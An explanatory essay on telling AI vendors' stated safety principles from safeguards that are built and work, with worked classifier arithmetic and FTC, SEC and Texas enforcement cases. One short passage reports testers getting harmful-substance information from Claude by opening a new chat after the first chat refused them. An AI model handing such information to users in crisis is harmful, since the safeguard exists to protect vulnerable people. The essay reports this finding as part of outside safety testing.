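# Telling AI vendors' safety principles from safeguards that exist and work

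## What a safety claim says, and what would show that it is true

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products publish statements about how safe those products are. Some statements are broad, such as "we put safety first", while others name a specific filter, error rate or certificate. Customers, regulators and the public rely on these statements because few of them can inspect an AI system themselves. The vendor holds the model, the test results and the records of how the product behaved in use.

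How far anyone can rely on a vendor's word depends on what the vendor has asserted. Vendors often put a statement about their values on the same web page as a statement that a filter works, and an outsider could only show the statement about the filter to be false.

Mental health support illustrates the problem. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that millions of people use chatbots as their main or only source of mental health support, and that products detect and respond to risk in different, often opaque ways. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, have both published statements of concern for users in distress. What would show that a vendor has acted on that concern?

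### Principles, commitments, policies and controls

A safety claim is any statement by a vendor that a reader could take as information about how safe its product or conduct is. This definition is broad, so it helps to divide claims into kinds.

A principle states an aim or value without specifying what anyone will do or when. "The wellbeing of our users matters to us" is a principle. A commitment is a public promise to do something, such as "we will add crisis resources to the app by June", though it may be too vague to check. A policy is a written rule about what management expects to happen, such as "the app must offer a crisis line to any user who expresses suicidal intent". A control, or safeguard, is the technical measure or working procedure meant to prevent, detect or limit a named harm. In this example, it would be the software that scans messages and displays the crisis line.

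The last two are easy to confuse. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a rulebook for federal managers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), treats policies as statements of what management expects and procedures as the actions that carry them out. The public usually gets to read an AI vendor's policies but never sees those actions.

### Five stages of a safeguard

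The path from a safety claim on a website to less harm for people has five stages, and things can go wrong at several points along it.

| Stage | What is true at this stage | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The vendor has told people that the safeguard exists or will exist | The statement itself, with its date |
| Specified | Someone has written down what the safeguard must do, where and when | A policy or design document that gives triggers, coverage and responses |
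| Built | The safeguard exists in the product in question | Code, a configuration record or a demonstration on the live product |
| Operating | The safeguard ran as described throughout a stated period | Logs for the whole period, with outages and changes |
| Effective | The safeguard prevents, detects or limits the harm often enough to meet its aim | Tests on cases with known answers, and measurements from real use |

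Evidence for one stage does not establish the next, though it can give some support to earlier stages. For example, a log of a running classifier is fairly good evidence that somebody built one. Security assessors already divide the later stages similarly. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which the US standards agency NIST maintains for government information systems, an assessor determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These are three separate findings, and a control can pass the first two and fail the third.

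### A self-harm classifier, from slogan to test

Take the sentence "we are committed to protecting vulnerable users". Almost nothing that happens afterwards could prove it false. To make it checkable, the vendor has to settle which users, which harm, which conversations, which interface and what happens on a detection. An invented version might read:

> Since January 1, a classifier has scanned every English-language conversation on our consumer website and mobile apps. When it detects signs of suicidal intent or self-harm, the app displays a banner with a local crisis line. The classifier detects at least 90% of such conversations.

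A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "shows signs of self-harm risk" and everything else. Each clause can now be false, and each needs different evidence.

The first kind of evidence is a policy document. Anthropic has one on suicide and self-harm, which opens with a commitment to "the safety and wellbeing of users" and then describes specific safeguards. Automated systems in the consumer app look for expressions of suicidal thoughts, requests for help with somebody else's crisis, and fiction about self-harm, and a detection leads to a banner with crisis services. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that a separate detection system produces the banner, and that the banner does not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it. An outsider could check these details, but the documents give no detection threshold, logs or error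 rates. A document like this proves that the vendor has stated a safeguard and specified it to the extent of the detail given, but not that the vendor has built it.

The next piece of evidence is a configuration record, such as an export from the live system that lists the classifier's version, the threshold at which it fires, the products in which it is switched on, and the date. This proves that the classifier is "built", but only for those products on that day. In December 2025, Anthropic described its classifier as running on conversations on Claude.ai, its own consumer service. A company that uses the same model through the API, which lets other firms' software call the model, cannot infer from that description that its own users will ever see a banner.

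Outside testing can also show that a safeguard exists and works. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how the children's advocacy group tested Claude's consumer apps in January and February 2026. When testers signaled a crisis, a panel appeared with options to call or text a helpline. For the consumer apps in those weeks, this result is better proof than any policy document. The review did not cover the API or business versions.

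The next piece of evidence is a year of logs. Suppose the vendor's servers recorded 40 million conversations and the classifier's log has entries for 39.2 million. Two percent, or about a week's worth, went unscanned, and an examiner could tell from the dates whether the gaps were scattered or whether someone switched the classifier off in March. The log would also record each change of version, which matters because the GAO standards require managers who used substantially different controls during a period to evaluate each one separately. A vendor that replaced its classifier in July would therefore have only about half a year of evidence for each version.

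Logs have one large blind spot. In a log, a conversation that the classifier missed looks exactly like a harmless one.

So the final clause, the 90%, needs an outcome test, and here the arithmetic is unkind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Apply that rate to a service with a million weekly users, and 1,500 of them are in this group. Now suppose that the classifier catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else (both numbers are made up):

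- It flags 1,350 people at risk and misses 150.
- It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users.
- Of the 11,335 people it flags, about 12% are at risk.

The classifier here catches 90% of real cases (its recall), and 12% of its flags are correct (its precision). Its overall accuracy is about 99%, but a classifier that never flagged anybody would score 99.85%, because real cases are so rare. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a vendor's claim that its classifier is "99% accurate" for a rare event.

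Low precision may be sensible when a detection triggers a banner, which the user can dismiss, but it would be alarming if a detection led to a call to the police. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer help that nobody needs than miss someone. OpenAI likewise accepts some false alarms to get useful recall.

Recall is harder to measure. In the example, a reviewer who picked unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 users to find a single miss. Testers therefore build collections of hard cases. OpenAI does this, and warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The correct answers are also uncertain, because when OpenAI asked clinicians whether a model's response was desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

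Readers can also easily credit one safeguard with another's test results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, and in 86% of longer test conversations, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures measure the model's own replies, not how often the separate classifier misses someone, and the tests left out the standing instructions that Claude gets on Claude.ai.

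A safeguard can also run and still fall short, and sometimes the vendor reports this itself. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocking system, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and that the model's safety training could degrade over long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

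Last, whether the banner is "effective" depends on its aim. A good detection test is enough to show whether it puts a crisis line in front of people who express suicidal intent. Showing that it meets the original aim, to protect vulnerable users, would require finding out whether people who see it get help and come to less harm, which none of the figures above measures.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

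Auditors distinguish two of the ways a control can fail, using terms that appear often in audit reports and certificates. Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its aim if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it did run as described throughout a stated period.

If the crisis banner appears only after the tenth alarming message, the design is bad, even if the software does this flawlessly every time. If the banner is meant to appear at once but an update disables it for three weeks, the failure is in the operation rather than the design.

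The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies, and its rules on testing controls carry over to AI quite well. PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching the work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. For the classifier, the strongest test would be to type risky messages into the live product and see what happens. The standard also has a useful asymmetry, in that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. (A single slip does not sink a control, however. PCAOB allows for some deviations.)

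An auditor can judge the design of a rule like "two people must sign every large payment" mostly by thinking it through, and the PCAOB ordinarily accepts interviews, observation and documents as sufficient for this. A classifier's design has to be judged by measuring whether it would catch most people at risk if it ran exactly as described. An auditor who has only read the design document and confirmed from the logs that the software ran all year still doesn't know whether it catches those people, which is what a user cares about. The same distinction between design and operation underlies SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's data controls, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains.

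### Who did the checking

The international terms for who checks a product come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main global standards bodies. In a first-party check, the organization that provides the product examines it. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, like a hospital that tests software before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Third parties issue certification, which ISO describes as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements.

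Under these definitions, a check is still first-party if the vendor hires an outside consultant but controls the work. ISO/IEC lists consumer advocacy groups and regulators among the second parties because they represent users. On that reading, Common Sense Media's review of Claude is a second-party check, although most people would call it third-party because in everyday usage the term just means an outsider.

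*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's own statements can draw on inside knowledge but come with a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may be free of that conflict but unable to see enough to judge the risk. Outsiders can still find problems with an ordinary account. Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thinking in one chat, where Claude refused to give them information about harmful substances. They then opened a new chat and got the information. But they could not count how often this happens to real users, because that would require the vendor's logs.

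### Safety-washing and its neighbors

Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority. The word is modeled on greenwashing, which goes back to Jay Westerveld's complaint about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and kept the savings on laundry.

Companies commonly use a few tactics to seem safer than they are. A company may concentrate on whichever approach to safety is most convenient. It may say "safety" when it means another quality customers like, such as politeness. It may set up a safety team and show it off to journalists, but give it little power. Or it may encourage the idea that people who worry about AI are cranks. None of these tactics requires a false statement, so checking a vendor's statements one by one will not always expose them. They harm people who trust the product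 too much, and they also weaken the incentive to make products safe, because a company whose safety label alone wins customers has less reason to do the work behind it.

Comparing AI vendors' safety claims to greenwashing makes the accusation seem a little easier to support than it is. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions, but AI safety has no such agreed measure, and researchers disagree about which work reduces risk at all. This is a difference of degree, since people also argue about what counts as green. A team that spends its time on biased outputs may sincerely regard that as safety work, and may be right. The accusation can easily become a way to attack people who favor a different approach. It is easier to support when the vendor has said something specific enough to be false.

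AI-washing and honest error are different problems that can look similar from outside. AI-washing means overstating what an AI product can do or how much a product uses AI. A vendor that sells "AI that understands distress" but runs a list of forty keywords is AI-washing, even if the list works. A vendor makes an honest error when it tests its classifier on tidy sample messages, gets 95%, and publishes the figure in good faith, but the classifier then does worse with teenagers who write in slang.

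The remaining case is a promise that the company meant at the time and later dropped. Common Sense Media, for instance, faults Anthropic because it "rolled back its flagship safety commitment". It is fair to hold that against a company, but dropping a promise doesn't by itself show that the promise was insincere. To argue that, one would need to know what the company did while the promise was in force. Motive is hard to prove in any of these cases, but US regulators can act against a deceptive claim without proving it.

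### Why publish principles at all

Vendors' statements about their values have some use, though a skeptic might want vendors to publish only test results.

Principles can guide the people who build a product. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations began from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company made the relevant goals more explicit, wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, had clinicians review its approach, and then trained and tested the model against the guides. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored the new model as compliant 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. This is first-party evidence, since OpenAI wrote the definitions, the test and the grading scheme, but a reader can still trace the steps from a stated principle to a measured result.

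Published principles also give outsiders a standard to judge a company by. Common Sense Media, which has been critical of Anthropic, praised the company for releasing the "constitution" it trains Claude on, because researchers, parents and policymakers can now compare Anthropic's conduct with it.

Critics say that much of the language in safety claims offers very little to compare. One item in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House is worded as a commitment but states only a principle: companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores this item by whether the company empowers a trust and safety team that it explicitly mentions. It is hard to see a better way to score it, but a company can mention a team without giving it the authority to delay a launch, and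 the word "generally" leaves room for nearly any exception.

### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to believe that a control exists because somebody has described it. A detailed policy makes this mistake easier, since numbered sections and named partners can make it feel like a working system. Such a policy shows only that the control has been specified. A reader who wants evidence that the control exists has to ask for a configuration record or try the product.

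A vendor may have a control that it has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential, and point out that developers already withhold some of them so that nobody can use them to break the safeguards. For example, publishing the exact threshold of a self-harm classifier would help people phrase requests to avoid triggering it. Anthropic's public documents don't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell from them whether the company has measured one.

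A vendor's silence is some evidence, but how much depends on who asked and on what terms. Public web pages omit information for many reasons. But if a large customer offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, asks for last year's miss rate and receives only another copy of the policy, the most likely explanations are that nobody measured the rate or that it is high.

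## Weapon scanners and AI detectors: how US regulators test marketing claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can legally compel a company to hand over the evidence behind its advertising, so a vendor will find it much harder to withhold a safeguard's failure rate from the FTC than from a customer. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has no special rules for AI, and the FTC judges an AI vendor's claims by the same test it has used for claims about mouthwash and television antennas.

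### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) explained the test in a letter to Congress. The test first requires a statement, omission or sales practice that is likely to mislead. A statement can be express, such as "detects all weapons", or implied by the advertisement as a whole, and accurate small print may not correct a false headline. An omission counts if the missing information would have kept the rest of the advertisement from misleading people, though sellers don't have to disclose everything a customer might like to know. The FTC does not have to show that the advertisement actually misled anyone.

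The FTC then asks how a reasonable customer would understand the claim. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it reads a claim made to doctors differently from one made to terminally ill patients. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

Many statements of principle avoid scrutiny at this step because the FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "We put safety first" would often count as puffery on its own, but it is riskier next to factual claims. In a 1978 case, a company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

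Finally, the claim has to be material, meaning it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. A vendor that publishes a false safety figure will therefore have trouble arguing that the figure didn't matter to customers.

The FTC is more hesitant to challenge claims about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since the seller of a bad one soon loses its customers. Few AI safeguards fit that description. For example, a school can own a weapon scanner for years without learning whether it would detect a gun.

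### Who must hold the evidence, and when

A seller can also break the law with a claim that nobody has shown to be false. The FTC's substantiation doctrine, set out in a companion policy statement, requires advertisers and their agencies to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. Customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none, so making it without grounds misleads them.

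The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs factors including the cost of getting the evidence, the harm if the claim is false and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim about a suicide-risk classifier should need better evidence than one about a tool that suggests recipes.

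Suppose a vendor advertises that its classifier catches 90% of risky conversations without having measured it, and a test six months later finds that it catches 92%. The vendor still violated the law when it published the figure. The FTC would probably let the matter drop, because in its view a lawsuit is often inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true. If it did sue, the FTC would have to prove that the vendor's evidence was inadequate.

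The FTC normally requests evidence from individual companies in private, and the public rarely hears about these inquiries while they are under way. If the agency hasn't brought a case against a vendor, that doesn't mean it has examined the vendor's claims and found them sound.

### Evolv: scanners that would "detect all weapons"

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express to stadiums, hospitals and schools. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry, and software flags those that look like weapons. When the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, over 800 schools in 40 states had the scanner.

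According to the FTC, Evolv told customers that the scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, so students could walk through without emptying their pockets. It also claimed that schools would spend 70% less on labor than with metal detectors. But the customer sets the scanner's sensitivity. A low setting lets more weapons through, and a high one stops more people with laptops and water bottles. Evolv could probably have found a setting to support either the claim about weapons or the claim about harmless items, but it had sold schools a scanner that was supposed to do both at once.

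In October 2022, someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through a school's scanner. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, which presumably means that half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, rather than that half of the alarms were false. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but said it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which is roughly how schools use ordinary metal detectors. The digital rights group EFF quoted the FTC's argument that the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection was only marketing, since the scanners respond only to metal.

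*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, reported records from one Evolv customer, Dorchester County, Maryland, where the scanners flagged 33,515 potential threats in 145,460 scans over seven months. Staff confirmed 123 weapons. The scanners raised an alarm on about 23% of scans, and about one alarm in 270 was for a weapon. A school may reasonably accept this trade-off, because searching a bag is quick and the scanners found many weapons. But that many false alarms is hard to reconcile with a promise to ignore harmless items, and the records can't include weapons the scanners missed.

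The FTC's second charge concerned a test that Evolv advertised as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university center in Mississippi, had tried out the scanner at an Ohio stadium in 2021. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences, all without telling customers. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv released a 25-page version of the report in which the scanner did relatively well. A 52-page version became public only because it was released by mistake in response to a records request. In that version, the scanner caught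 most guns but only 58% of knives. A buyer who sensibly asked for independent testing would have received the shorter report.

### What the schools got

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and it paid no fine. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), it may not make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Evolv may still talk about detection with that evidence, although some news coverage presented the order as a complete ban.

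Some schools also got 60 days to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC excluded any school or district that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. It likely excluded these buyers because they had seen how the product performed and still bought it or bought more.

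The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could obtain even this limited right to cancel, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the part of the law the FTC was using allows injunctions but not repayment of money. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought the cancellation right was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority but within it. In his view, a company that enforces a contract it won by deception is still violating the law, and a court can order it to stop as long as the order doesn't return past payments. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the case against Evolv but not this remedy. She argued that the order rewrote the contracts, which gave schools no right to cancel, and that releasing schools from future payments amounted to a refund. Under either view, schools could not use the order to recover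 money they had already paid.

Few schools took the offer. Evolv Technology (2025) reported that 5 of 65 eligible customers canceled, giving up 24 of 237 scanners, while four others bought more. This is some evidence that customers were satisfied, and a few had better grounds for satisfaction than experience alone. The security director of a California school district told Cera and Koppelman that he had officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through the machines. Their article warrants some caution because an investment fund affiliated with its publisher held Evolv shares. Other districts cited a drop in the number of weapons found after the scanners arrived, but that could happen either because students stopped bringing weapons or because the scanners missed more of them.

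Evolv said in response to the settlement that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. This is a generous reading of the complaint, which by Ferguson's account alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Still, the case was about what Evolv had told customers during a particular period, and no court weighed the evidence because the company settled. The FTC concluded that it had reason to believe certain past claims lacked support, but it did not certify the claims Evolv went on making. In the release about cancellations, for example, a school official says the scanners performed "at a superior level across the board". The order covers endorsements, so Evolv needs evidence for this one, but it didn't have to show the FTC that evidence before publishing.

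### Workado: 98% accurate on a different kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a piece of text. From November 2022 until about June 2024, its website made accuracy claims, including that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month. Errors by such tools can harm people, as when a teacher wrongly accuses a student of cheating.

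According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the model's results on academic text, where it did very well, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. The company also advertised that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had not trained the model on text from any of them. It also falsely claimed that the model had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

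The students had also tested their model on non-academic text, and their published results were evidence against the advertisement. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers used.

The two lower figures measure different things. An FTC press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy, but the complaint gives it as the share of AI-written text the tool caught. If half of the test pieces were by humans and both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human writing correctly, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. The FTC's remark that the tool was barely better than a coin toss is fair for a customer who wants to know whether AI-written copy would be caught. It is too harsh for a student worried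 about a false accusation, because a coin toss would wrongly flag half of all honest students, compared with about 4% for the tool under these assumptions.

In terms of the five stages, Workado had a working product and a real test result, but it lacked evidence with the right scope. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, addresses that gap. Workado must have reliable evidence when it first makes a claim about detection and each time it repeats it, and the evidence must be recent enough to support the claim. The company must keep the test data and any documents on how it kept test data separate from training data and why the test data suit the expected uses. It must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, such as customer complaints, for five years after a claim last appears. These requirements would make a decent checklist for buyers who want to question an accuracy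 figure.

The order lasts 20 years and requires Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement, but it includes no fine or refunds. Workado, like Evolv, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It can keep selling the same detector without publishing an accuracy rate, so customers may learn nothing new about how well the tool works.

### Business buyers and investors

Many buyers of AI products are companies, and the FTC protects them too. In August 2025 it sued Air AI for telling entrepreneurs and small businesses that its conversational AI could replace sales staff and that they could earn large sums or get their money back. The case ended in a judgment of $18 million, but the defendants have to pay only $50,000. The FTC usually suspends a judgment when defendants can't pay, and can demand the full sum if they lied about their finances. Customers may therefore get back far less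 than the headline figure in such a settlement.

In 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group, a US media company, and two marketing firms. They had offered small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to identify likely customers from conversations near their phones and other smart devices. The Desk (2026) quoted one pitch: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." According to the FTC, the service used no voice data at all. The firms also falsely claimed that consumers had opted in to the targeting. Consent is a safeguard, and small businesses that bought the service had little means of checking whether consumers had given it. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, which the FTC intends to give to their customers. The FTC made the orders final in August, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

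The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices AI-washing aimed at investors under securities law. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle AI-washing charges. Delphia had falsely claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders needed human help. The SEC asks whether a statement would matter to a reasonable investor, so a company can break these rules even if its customers are happy with the product. An SEC settlement over exaggerated automation also provides little evidence about whether the product is safe to use.

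### False claims and dangerous products

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, and of past FTC orders, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

Rytr offered a feature that turned a few typed words into a detailed customer review, with specifics the user never supplied. The FTC charged in 2024 that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. Lina Khan, then the chair, and the two other Democratic commissioners supported the case, while Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. Both dissenters objected that the complaint did not allege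 that anyone had posted the drafts, and Ferguson warned against treating a general-purpose technology as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. The FTC adopted much the same view when it withdrew the order a year later.

The distinction is between punishing a company for false statements about its product and restricting the product itself. Ferguson and Holyoak applied it consistently, since both had backed the complaint against Evolv. The FTC kept pursuing cases over marketing claims after the Action Plan. It finalized the Workado order a month after the plan and the Cox orders a year later, and by October 2026 it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. But only two of its five commissioner seats are filled. States also have their own deception laws, which Texas used against Pieces Technologies, a hospital software vendor.

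A rule against false claims has clear advantages, because developers know in advance that they need evidence for whatever they assert, and the FTC doesn't have to decide how accurate a text detector should be. Critics think the rule leaves too much out. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, welcomed the Workado case but asked the FTC to find the company's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so it can be unfair regardless of what the seller has said. EPIC also wanted outsiders to test the detector. The FTC declined both requests, replying that its order already fitted the conduct in the complaint and that a company's evidence could include independent testing.

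The critics have a point that if regulators act only on claims, the easiest way for a vendor to comply is to claim less. A chatbot company that advertises a self-harm classifier must have evidence for its claim, but a competitor that neither has nor advertises one has no such duty unless its silence misleads people. This is a reason for regulators to be careful about punishing vendors merely for being specific, and for lawmakers to require some safeguards or disclosures directly, which the FTC's deception test can't do.

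The FTC has also looked beyond whether claims are false. In the Cox case, it said the companies would have broken the law even if their listening service had worked as advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

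## One error in 100,000: a hospital software vendor's safety figure

In 2024 Texas used its consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software reads hospital patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment. The company had made an unusually specific safety claim, advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates, such as a mention of an operation the patient never had. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries to hand patients over and plan their discharge, so an unnoticed error could affect treatment.

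In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The company said it guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive expected to reach less than one error per million summaries. By November, it had lowered its advertised rate to "under 0.001%", or 1 in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*.

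The new rate was a hundred times lower than the old one. The drop might be a real improvement, since the chief executive had said in August that the rate was falling rapidly. It might also be a mistake. The August announcement gave the rate as "<.001", which as a decimal means less than 0.1%, and accidentally adding a percent sign to that number would produce the November claim. We can't tell from the published figures which happened.

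### The allegations and the settlement

The state announced a settlement on September 18, 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). The announcement described the company's accuracy figures as "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. It did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate.

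Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It also accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations and never mentioned the safety of its products. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation had consisted of an interview and extensive documents on the metrics, calculations and supporting evidence. The attorney general's office did not answer the publication's question about how it had investigated.

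The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, a district court has to approve such an assurance, but the Pieces case involved no trial of whether the advertised rate was accurate. The terms run for five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one. They include the following:

- If Pieces advertises an accuracy metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, reported that it can instead hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance.
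- It must not misrepresent the accuracy of its products.
- It must tell current and future customers about known or potentially harmful uses. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, customers must also get documentation on the training data, the intended uses, and the limitations and risks that the company knows of or reasonably could know of.
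- It must inform its directors and employees about the agreement and submit to compliance monitoring.

Pieces paid no fine, although Texas law allowed civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims*, 2024). The agreement sets no maximum error rate. Pieces could keep advertising an error rate of 1 in 100,000 if the figure was accurate and the company explained it.

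### How many summaries the claim needed

Even if Pieces had reviewed 100,000 summaries and found no severe errors, that would not be enough to support the claim, because the result could easily be luck. A sample of that size would contain no severe errors about 37% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, and about 14% of the time if the rate were double that.

Statisticians handle this by asking how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. Call the true rate p, and suppose that reviewers check n summaries, each with the same independent chance of containing a severe error. The chance that one summary is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual cutoff for "implausible" is 5%:

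(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The equation therefore becomes np ≈ 3, or:

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no severe errors in n summaries, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, reviewers need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, compared with about 3,000 for the August claim of 1 in 1,000.

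Pieces had enough summaries for such a test. By November 2023 it had drafted more than 2 million, about half of them since the August announcement. But if the rate had fallen a hundredfold in between, only summaries from the improved system would be evidence for the new figure, and the company would have had to check up to a third of the summaries drafted since August. The chief executive's goal of one error per million would have required 3 million clean summaries, more than the company had reported writing by then.

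Checking them would also take a lot of work. Clinical Trials Arena reported that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. Searching only for severe errors would presumably be faster, but a vendor would still understandably want software to do most of the reading.

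According to its spokesperson, Pieces picked summaries at random and used a second AI system to compare them with the medical records and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected any errors. This is a sensible use of scarce physician time, and the physician's review removes false alarms. But if the second system misses an error, no physician sees the summary and it counts as clean.

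Suppose the review process catches only 80% of severe errors. Reviewers then find errors at a rate of 0.8p instead of p, so a clean sample shows only that 0.8p is below about 3/n. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3.75/n, and the number of summaries needed rises from 300,000 to about 375,000. At a catch rate of 50%, it would be 600,000.

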